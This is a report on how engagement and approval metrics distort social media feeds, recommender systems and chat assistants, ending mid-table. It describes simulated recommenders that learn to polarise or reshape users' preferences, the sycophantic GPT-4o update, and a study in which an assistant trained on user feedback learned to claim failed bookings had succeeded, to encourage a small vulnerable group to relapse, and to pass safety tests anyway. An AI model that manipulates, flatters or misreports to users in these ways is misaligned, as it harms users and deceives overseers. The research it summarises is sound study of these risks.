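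BuzzFeed was losing traffic at the time, so Peretti had a reason to complain, but political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain said that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but that in the end "you use what works". The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, but their accounts are more credible because they admit to having become nastier themselves.

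The evidence about users is mixed. Repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many people thought their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook compared users with and without the new ranking, it found that 0.5 per cent more people with the new ranking were at the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook, and that a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. Such comparisons are normally better evidence than a trend over time, but publishers and political parties wrote the same posts for everybody. If posts became angrier, users without the new ranking would have seen angrier posts too, and the comparison would understate the harm.

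This is Campbell's second claim in practice, since the metric changed what people wrote as well as which posts others saw. Facebook then made several corrections:

- In spring 2020, for posts about health and civic matters, it reduced the boost for material likely to draw comments and reshares as it passed from user to user.
- In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.
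- It gradually cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, every emoji reaction had counted for five likes since 2017. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* adds that internal research had linked the angry one to misinformation and low-quality news.

Employees had wanted to extend the 2020 correction to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing this, reported Zuckerberg's answer in a memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had introduced MSI, its score for meaningful social interactions, to serve users' wellbeing, and was now using it to decide which improvements to launch.

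### Bringing people back with notifications

A product team can also raise engagement without changing the feed. Suppose 600 of a product's 1,000 users are satisfied, and on an ordinary day 80 per cent of them return, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Of the 560 people who return, 86 per cent are satisfied. The team concludes that daily returns are a good sign of satisfaction and sets out to increase them.

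It starts sending everyone a daily notification. Now 90 per cent of satisfied users and 70 per cent of the others return, 820 people in total. Returns have risen by 46 per cent, but the number of satisfied users is still 600. Only 66 per cent of those who return are satisfied, so a return visit is now weaker evidence of satisfaction.

The team has treated return visits as a cause of satisfaction when they are a result of it. Ashton's dog made the same mistake when it pressed the barometer's button to get a high reading. An A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get a change with others who don't, would not reveal the mistake if it measured only return visits, because it would correctly show that notifications bring people back.

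Neither Ashton nor Karwowski and colleagues studied notifications or any other feature of commercial products, so applying their work here is an inference. The comparison is also imperfect because the dog lost points by pressing the button, whereas a team judged on daily returns gains by sending notifications. If Karwowski and colleagues' results apply here, the harm might come late, after the team has run out of improvements that raise both satisfaction and returns.

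Some notifications are useful, such as those about a message from a friend. To find out whether its notifications are useful, the team could send them to a random half of its users and ask both halves how satisfied they are. It could not safely assume that people who leave notifications on want them. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a lawsuit by Massachusetts, young users rarely change their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try.

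### What engagement gets right

Platforms have a good reason to rank by engagement, because it keeps people using them. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that users given engagement-ranked feeds in experiments consistently spend more time on a platform, and are more likely to stay, than users given chronological ones. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

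Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one can also lower the quality of what users see. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. On Twitter, users with the chronological feed saw about 8 per cent more borderline abusive tweets. Engagement ranking doesn't explain all of the difference, because the platforms' normal feeds also used separate measures of quality.

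The figures on time spent are a weaker defence, because they show that engagement ranking increases use, but it is disputed whether more use means more value. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, independent of the company, that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on wellbeing either.

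Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, too little for most experiments to detect. A feed could waste or save a few minutes of everyone's day without changing anyone's answer to a question about life satisfaction.

### Adding other signals

Most platforms already combine engagement with other information. Many give each post a quality score, from human raters or a model trained on their judgements, and lower the ranking of spam, clickbait or sensational videos. This often reduces engagement at first. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. It had recovered after three months, and then rose above that of users without the change. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random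 group of users, they were slightly more active after one month but less active after two years.

The length of a test therefore matters. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, and on that schedule YouTube might have dropped an improvement and Facebook might have kept a mistake. In these cases better quality conflicted with short-term engagement but served long-term engagement, so a company could reduce the conflict without giving up its commercial aims.

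Several workshop participants had found that engaging posts tended to be of lower quality. Zuckerberg similarly wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This pattern is easy to exaggerate. If a feed shows only posts with a high combined score for engagement and quality, it will include dull but accurate posts and gripping but bad ones, and leave out those that are both dull and bad. Engagement and quality will then look negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among posts in general.

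Platforms can also ask users directly, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few users answer, so the platform trains a model to predict how the rest would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between the predicted and actual answers, but even weak predictions can help. When Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Survey answers also become a target once they decide the ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used such surveys, although a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as far from pervasive.

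Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of this and similar ideas. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives. The changes included moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and adding news from reliable sources.

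On average, the alternatives reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The result for X suggests that its ranking could be improved even if the only goal were to increase time spent. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

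Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change. Most of the decline came from the version that added news and from one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Reducing hostility may benefit society enough to justify a slightly worse experience for users, but it is a different goal from giving them what they value, and a platform would have to choose which to optimise for.

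### Features that reduce use

The conflict is sharpest when a feature is meant to help people use a product less. In August 2026 a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified in the same trial that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of children's safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Both statements are testimony by former employees, not court findings, but they fit Stepanov's memo, written six years earlier about a different product.

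Low use of the break reminder is poor evidence that hardly any teenagers wanted it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to choose to, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. The option was the same, so most of the difference must come from the default rather than from what people wanted. For the same reason, the 35 per cent figure doesn't prove that people liked having the counts hidden. To learn whether teenagers valued the reminder, Meta would have had to turn it on for some of them and ask.

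## How users change when a system optimises a measure of them

Asking teenagers whether they value a break reminder is informative only if the product hasn't already changed their answers. Campbell's claim about distorted processes suggests it might have, since the process on a social media platform includes the users. In Facebook's case, publishers and political parties changed what they posted. What ordinary users enjoy, post and click on can also change, and some users come to care about the numbers for their own sake.

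### Changing tastes instead of serving them

Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and a recommender earns a point for each click. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing articles earns 12 points on average. Now suppose each right-wing article annoys the reader and multiplies the chance of a click on later left-wing articles by 1.1, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Showing seven right-wing articles first brings the reader to that limit and earns about 0.7 points. The other 23 recommendations earn 17.25, for a total of about 18, so the recommender earns about 50 per cent more by making the reader more partisan.

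The multiplier is invented, but the other figures come from a simulation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They call this behaviour user tampering, meaning that a recommender manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later.

In their formal account, a recommendation affects whether the user clicks, and clicks produce reward, as the designers intend. But clicks also depend on the user's interests, which the system never observes. Two students might both click on three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but the interested student is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

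Reading can also change people's interests, so a recommendation can affect reward indirectly by changing what the user clicks on later. If this can raise the total reward, a reinforcement learning system could learn to tamper with users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. The system can learn to do this without any concept of an opinion, by finding that certain sequences of recommendations produce more reward.

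Researchers have proposed ways to prevent AI agents from interfering with their own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies don't carry over to a system that changes its users, because the formula for the reward stays the same. One remedy could be adapted by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original interests predicts, instead of the actual clicks. But a user who later became interested in politics for unrelated reasons would still see very little political content.

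One experiment tested whether a recommender system would learn to tamper with its users' preferences, by training a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. With partisan users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of its 30 recommendations finding out which side they were on. It then showed them mostly articles from the opposing side, which made them favour their own side more strongly, and in the second half it switched to articles from their own side. It did not do this to the centrist, whom no recommendation could polarise.

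Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. The simulation therefore shows that a learner can exploit such an effect, but does not measure how strong the effect is in real people. Tampering earned little more reward than a simple recommender that chose at random for ten steps and then stuck with whatever had worked best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though other good policies existed. It is also mildly reassuring, since a platform might lose little by avoiding tampering. However, the simple recommender's random choices would also have polarised users slightly.

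Users can also become easier to engage by becoming more predictable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who chose less randomly once they had certain tastes, which made them easier to engage. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they began with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

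| What the recommender maximised | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores, long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored best when judged by users' current preferences, which drive the clicks that a platform records, and worst on the other two scores. Training on all three scores largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, though it left engagement lower than with the recommender that maximised only immediate engagement.

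The researchers acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the incentive to shift preferences would show, and that nobody had yet measured how often harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. A real platform would have to infer preferences from clicks. In the simulation, a model trained on past choices did this well enough to rank the recommenders correctly, but it relied on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

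Training a recommender to optimise only for immediate results does not fully prevent harmful influence on users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimises only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one that optimises over a longer period may learn to avoid it. But a longer period also gives slow manipulation time to work, so no planning horizon is safe in general.

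### Learning from likes

Evidence from real users supports a simpler process, in which people learn from the numbers a platform shows them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. About half of the users had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline passenger's forcible removal from an overbooked flight. The researchers identified expressions of moral outrage with a classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets.

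When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user posted 2 to 3 per cent more outraged tweets the next day. The estimate allows for how often the user tweeted, how much outrage they had recently expressed and how much feedback other tweets received.

This effect is small. Brady and colleagues suggest that it could add up over time and across a network, but they also found that recent feedback mattered less to people with a longer history on Twitter, so one can't simply compound the daily figure. News could also explain part of the association, because a scandal may make a user's angry tweets popular one day and give them more to be angry about the next. The result held when the researchers controlled for events that affected everyone on a given day, but events that mattered only to a user's own circle could still contribute. Two experiments on a simulated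 version of Twitter, which are less open to this objection, also supported the learning explanation, but they had only 240 participants in total.

If people learn from likes in the way that reinforcement learning theory describes, unexpected feedback should affect their behaviour most. Unexpectedly high feedback predicted more outrage in both groups of users, but unexpectedly low feedback predicted less outrage only in the politically engaged group. People also seemed to copy those around them, since their outrage depended less on likes in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common.

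Later studies have tested parts of this explanation. In an experiment reported in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, more likes made people say they were more likely to post something similar, and dislikes had nearly as large an opposite effect. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* found that adolescents on Instagram adjusted to likes faster than adults. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* found that models combining habit with learning from likes fitted people's posting better than an earlier model based on learning alone. The Instagram and habit studies modelled when people post, so they don't show whether likes make posts angrier.

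Stronger evidence supports a related claim, that messages with moral and emotional language spread further. Brady, Rathje and colleagues tested this in a preregistered replication with a sample of 849,266. FORRT's replication database entry, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, reports a pooled estimate of a 13 per cent increase in spread (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 20 per cent). If outrage spreads further, it probably also earns more feedback for people to learn from, but the replication did not test whether they learn from it.

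People who post more outrage do not necessarily feel more of it. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they posted a tweet, and found that readers consistently inferred more outrage than the users reported. The classifier in the study of likes was trained on readers' labels, so it also measured how outraged a tweet looked. Likes may therefore teach people an angrier style without making them much angrier. The style can still do harm, because readers who overestimate the outrage also come to overestimate the hostility between groups.

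### Clicking to steer the feed

Some people change their behaviour deliberately because they know a platform will use it to choose what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no new information.

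People told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general public's taste in music. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped more within five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback.

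Participants may have been following what they took to be a hint from the researchers. That doesn't easily explain why people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people given no new information, since their instructions didn't mention the buttons. However, if people were steering the algorithm, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to being told what it counted, but they didn't. Cen and colleagues think participants may have assumed from experience that likes matter most, whatever the instructions said.

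In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described how they steered the algorithms on real platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a lot over ten runs. One person wanted to hear more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a passing interest out of their records.

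When users click and like things to steer their recommendations, those actions become poorer evidence of taste, because the same person may respond differently to the same song under a different algorithm. Suppose a listener hears 20 songs, enjoys 10 and clicks "like" on 5 of those. Under a new algorithm that chooses worse songs, the listener enjoys only 8 but clicks "like" on all 8, hoping to improve the recommendations. Likes have risen by 60 per cent while enjoyment has fallen by 20 per cent, so an experiment that compared the two algorithms by counting likes would favour the worse one.

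Unlike the loan applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, who all want a higher score, listeners usually want the platform to understand their tastes correctly. They may click dishonestly for that reason. The platform can't correct for this by subtracting a constant from everyone's likes, because some people exaggerate their interest and others hide it.

The experiment involved music and explicit hints about the algorithm, whereas people on most platforms have to guess what counts. It shows that people adapt, but not how badly this distorts a commercial platform's records. Such adaptation also makes it harder to detect user tampering from clicks. If someone starts clicking on more political posts, their interests may have changed, or they may be trying to change the feed.

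### When the score becomes the goal

A number can also change what a person is trying to achieve. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, neither of which came with a score.

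What Nguyen calls value capture starts with a person or group whose values are subtle or still developing. An institution or product offers a simpler version of those values, often a number, and "the simplified version takes over", as he put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). For example, someone may join Twitter to connect with people and end up caring more about likes and followers. The change can be hard to notice. An academic may sincerely claim to value understanding but judge every paper by its citations.

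Exercise tracking is a good test of this idea because the score often seems to help. Nguyen accepts that people buy Fitbits for motivation and that the devices seem to get them walking more, though he offers this as an observation, not a measured effect. A step target is easy to follow on a busy day, when "being healthy" is too vague an aim to guide anyone. Nguyen does not count following the target as value capture if the person sometimes checks whether the steps still serve the larger aim. Someone using the score this way would rest when their knees started to hurt, whereas someone whose values had been captured would keep walking in pain to reach the daily total.

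Nguyen objects to value capture mainly because it stops people adjusting their values to suit their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he at first tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy and restored. A climber who never questioned the scale might have kept going unhappily or given up. Nguyen is less sure that value capture violates people's autonomy, since people get many of their values from others and often choose a tracker precisely because it will influence them.

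This account is compatible with some scores being helpful, but it doesn't include a way to weigh their benefits against their harms. Someone who would otherwise get no exercise could benefit greatly from a step target, even if they never question it. The harms should be greater when the score leaves out more of what matters, or when many different people adopt the same one.

Nguyen's evidence consists mostly of personal observations and other scholars' case studies, in which value capture is hard to separate from ordinary incentives. Sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that after a magazine began to rank American law schools, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. But some had a practical reason, because employers also look at the rankings. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer case of value capture, because governments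 became very keen to move up the ranking although it carried no concrete reward. They largely ignored the accompanying report, including its warning that the index was a gross simplification. However, prestige may have been enough to motivate them.

### Which preferences count

The couple with the Fitbits may have had an excellent holiday by their new standard. If their goal is now step counts, the proxy and the goal are the same, and there is a Goodhart effect only if one judges the holiday by what they wanted before.

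Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this problem with a man called Bob, to whom a system can either show conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob would rate the conspiracy material at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the material ten times scores 800 by his preferences at the time of each showing, 1,000 by his final preferences and −1,000 by his original ones.

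Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe somebody who dreads exercise, tries it and comes to love it. Nguyen himself avoided most physical activity for two decades, and a system that stuck to his original preferences would have kept him away from climbing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone sometimes cannot show which preferences should count. They compare eight possible answers:

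| What the system should aim for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please. With Bob, this takes three steps. |
| Satisfy their final preferences | Influence pays even sooner. With Bob, one step is enough. |
| Satisfy their initial preferences | The system ignores later changes of mind and may prevent them. |
| Satisfy the preferences they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on these preferences, which may be bad ones. |
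| Satisfy their preferences at each moment, without altering how those preferences develop | Often the system can do little or nothing. |
| Consider only the next moment | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable. |
| Satisfy one privileged set of preferences, such as those free of certain biases | Somebody has to decide which set is right. |
| Act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as good as doing nothing | A single objection can rule out almost everything. |

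Optimising for people's initial preferences gives poor results when they change their minds for good reasons, and can even lead a system to change someone for the worse, although it may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

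Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling gives priority to a user's considered preferences over impulsive ones. That is reasonable when a person regrets staying up late with an app, but it doesn't help when a person has thought at length about their new beliefs and still holds them.

Nguyen's argument draws attention to how the preferences developed, which all eight answers leave out. He tried several sports and several ways of climbing, and dropped the goals that made him miserable. Bob became a conspiracy theorist because a system chose his material for him. This difference may explain why one change seems acceptable and the other does not. But it is hard to turn into a rule, because people can be fully informed when they agree to an influence and still stop questioning the result, and nobody has said how much questioning is enough.

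Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a simple solution but are cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A platform could also treat conflicting answers as a warning. If a new feed looks good by users' current preferences but bad by their earlier ones, as in the 2022 simulation, higher engagement is not enough to justify it, and the platform would need to find out how those preferences changed.

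## How chat assistants drift when judged on approval and return visits

A chat assistant writes each reply for one person and can fit it to whatever that person has just typed, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. If the assistant's developer trains it on users' approval, or picks new versions by how often users come back, those measures shape the advice people get. The best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

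### From a thumbs-up to a different model

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan, gets a flattering answer and clicks the thumbs-up. The developer can add that click to the ratings that train its reward model, then train the assistant to write answers that the model scores highly. If flattery earned more thumbs-ups, the next version will flatter more, even with users who never rate an answer.

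Ratings and return visits can also affect which model a developer releases, because companies typically run A/B tests of candidate versions before a launch and compare them on both measures. Suppose ten candidates differ slightly, by accident, in how flattering they are. If flattered users come back more often, picking the version with the best figures selects for flattery, even if no candidate was trained on ratings.

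*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn flaws in people's judgements into a stronger tendency for the model to agree with users. Suppose, for example, that raters prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a difference in score of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). If the model originally gave that answer 20 per cent of the time, it would now give it 65 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and 93 per cent with β = 0.05, even though raters prefer the candid answer 45 per cent of the time.

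Sycophancy may begin before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found it in models trained only to predict text, although a later check did not find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. Training on approval could still strengthen sycophancy that was already there.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta uses approval and engagement to train and test the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company's stated goal was engagement, which it split into breadth (how regularly people used the characters during a week) and depth (how much they used them when they did). Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on these rankings supplied the main training signal. Other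 models predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or click the thumbs-up, and these predictions helped select training examples.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The exception was version 12, which hardly changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent. On prompts from real users, the reward model had rated version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, an unusually high share, but on prompts from internal testers it did so in only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning, and later versions raised engagement again.

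This remedy keeps the reward model in line with engagement but doesn't check whether engagement is good for users. The team also tracked other qualities, such as safety and how well characters followed their instructions, but it still defined success in the release tests as more engagement. A one-week test cannot show whether people are glad of the extra conversations a few months later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

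The best-documented case of approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it the following Monday. Over the weekend, users complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also caused more serious problems by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

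OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Even a useful signal can weaken the main one if it gets too much weight, just as a heavy weight on comments can change which post comes first in a feed.

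OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, so we can't tell from it how much the clicks contributed on their own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite account in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

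Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and according to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

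The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had been more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. In either case, OpenAI chose good figures over the doubts of a few experts, which it later called "the wrong call".

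The A/B test probably measured what it was meant to measure, since its participants liked the model and came back. But it could not distinguish users who returned because the advice was good from those who returned because it was pleasant.

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B tests look good.
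- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Testers' judgements count for more, and some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- Long-term satisfaction has more weight in how the company uses feedback.

OpenAI also changed the training. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes a reward signal aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy.

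The rollback achieved less than OpenAI's statements suggested. The company described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March, one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

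The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reports of this kind can't show how often such crises happen, or how many would have happened anyway, but they illustrate why flattery can be harmful when someone asks about a delusion.

### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company judges ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people finish what they came to do. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. The same announcement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

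Dropping time spent as a measure makes sense for an assistant, because a good answer often ends the conversation. Return visits are harder to interpret because, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they are good evidence of value only if nothing else draws people back. A person who returns every evening may have found a good tutor, or a companion that always takes their side. HH did well on daily returns, so judging it by that figure would not have prevented the April mistake.

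In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Their account does not show that OpenAI made the model more flattering to reach this goal. But once daily use had become a target as well as a sign of usefulness, Campbell would expect people to start distorting their work to raise it.

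### Learning which users to exploit

OpenAI stopped after three days, so the episode doesn't show how far training on user feedback could go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant towards replies users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

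In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the assistant learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

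In conversations that resembled therapy, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. The researchers divided these users into a majority who rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when the minority made up only 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

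Training on user approval rewards an assistant for treating these groups differently. If 98 per cent of users approve only of sound advice and 2 per cent only of encouragement, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98 per cent, while an assistant that can tell the groups apart pleases them all. The harm is also hard to detect because an average over all users barely changes. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

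Two remedies worked less well than the researchers had expected. Adding safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

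These results depend on invented users. The researchers chose settings in which harmful replies would earn good ratings, and they described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also appeared without that description. A commercial developer would normally combine clicks with other signals, as OpenAI did. The study shows that ordinary training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a small group of users if their feedback rewards it, but not how many real users give such feedback.

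### Why people liked being told they were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people respond to an AI that takes their side, after first measuring how often 11 leading models did so. Across three sets of personal questions and statements, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

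They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The table compares the supportive AI with the critical one in the first and third experiments:

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
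|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
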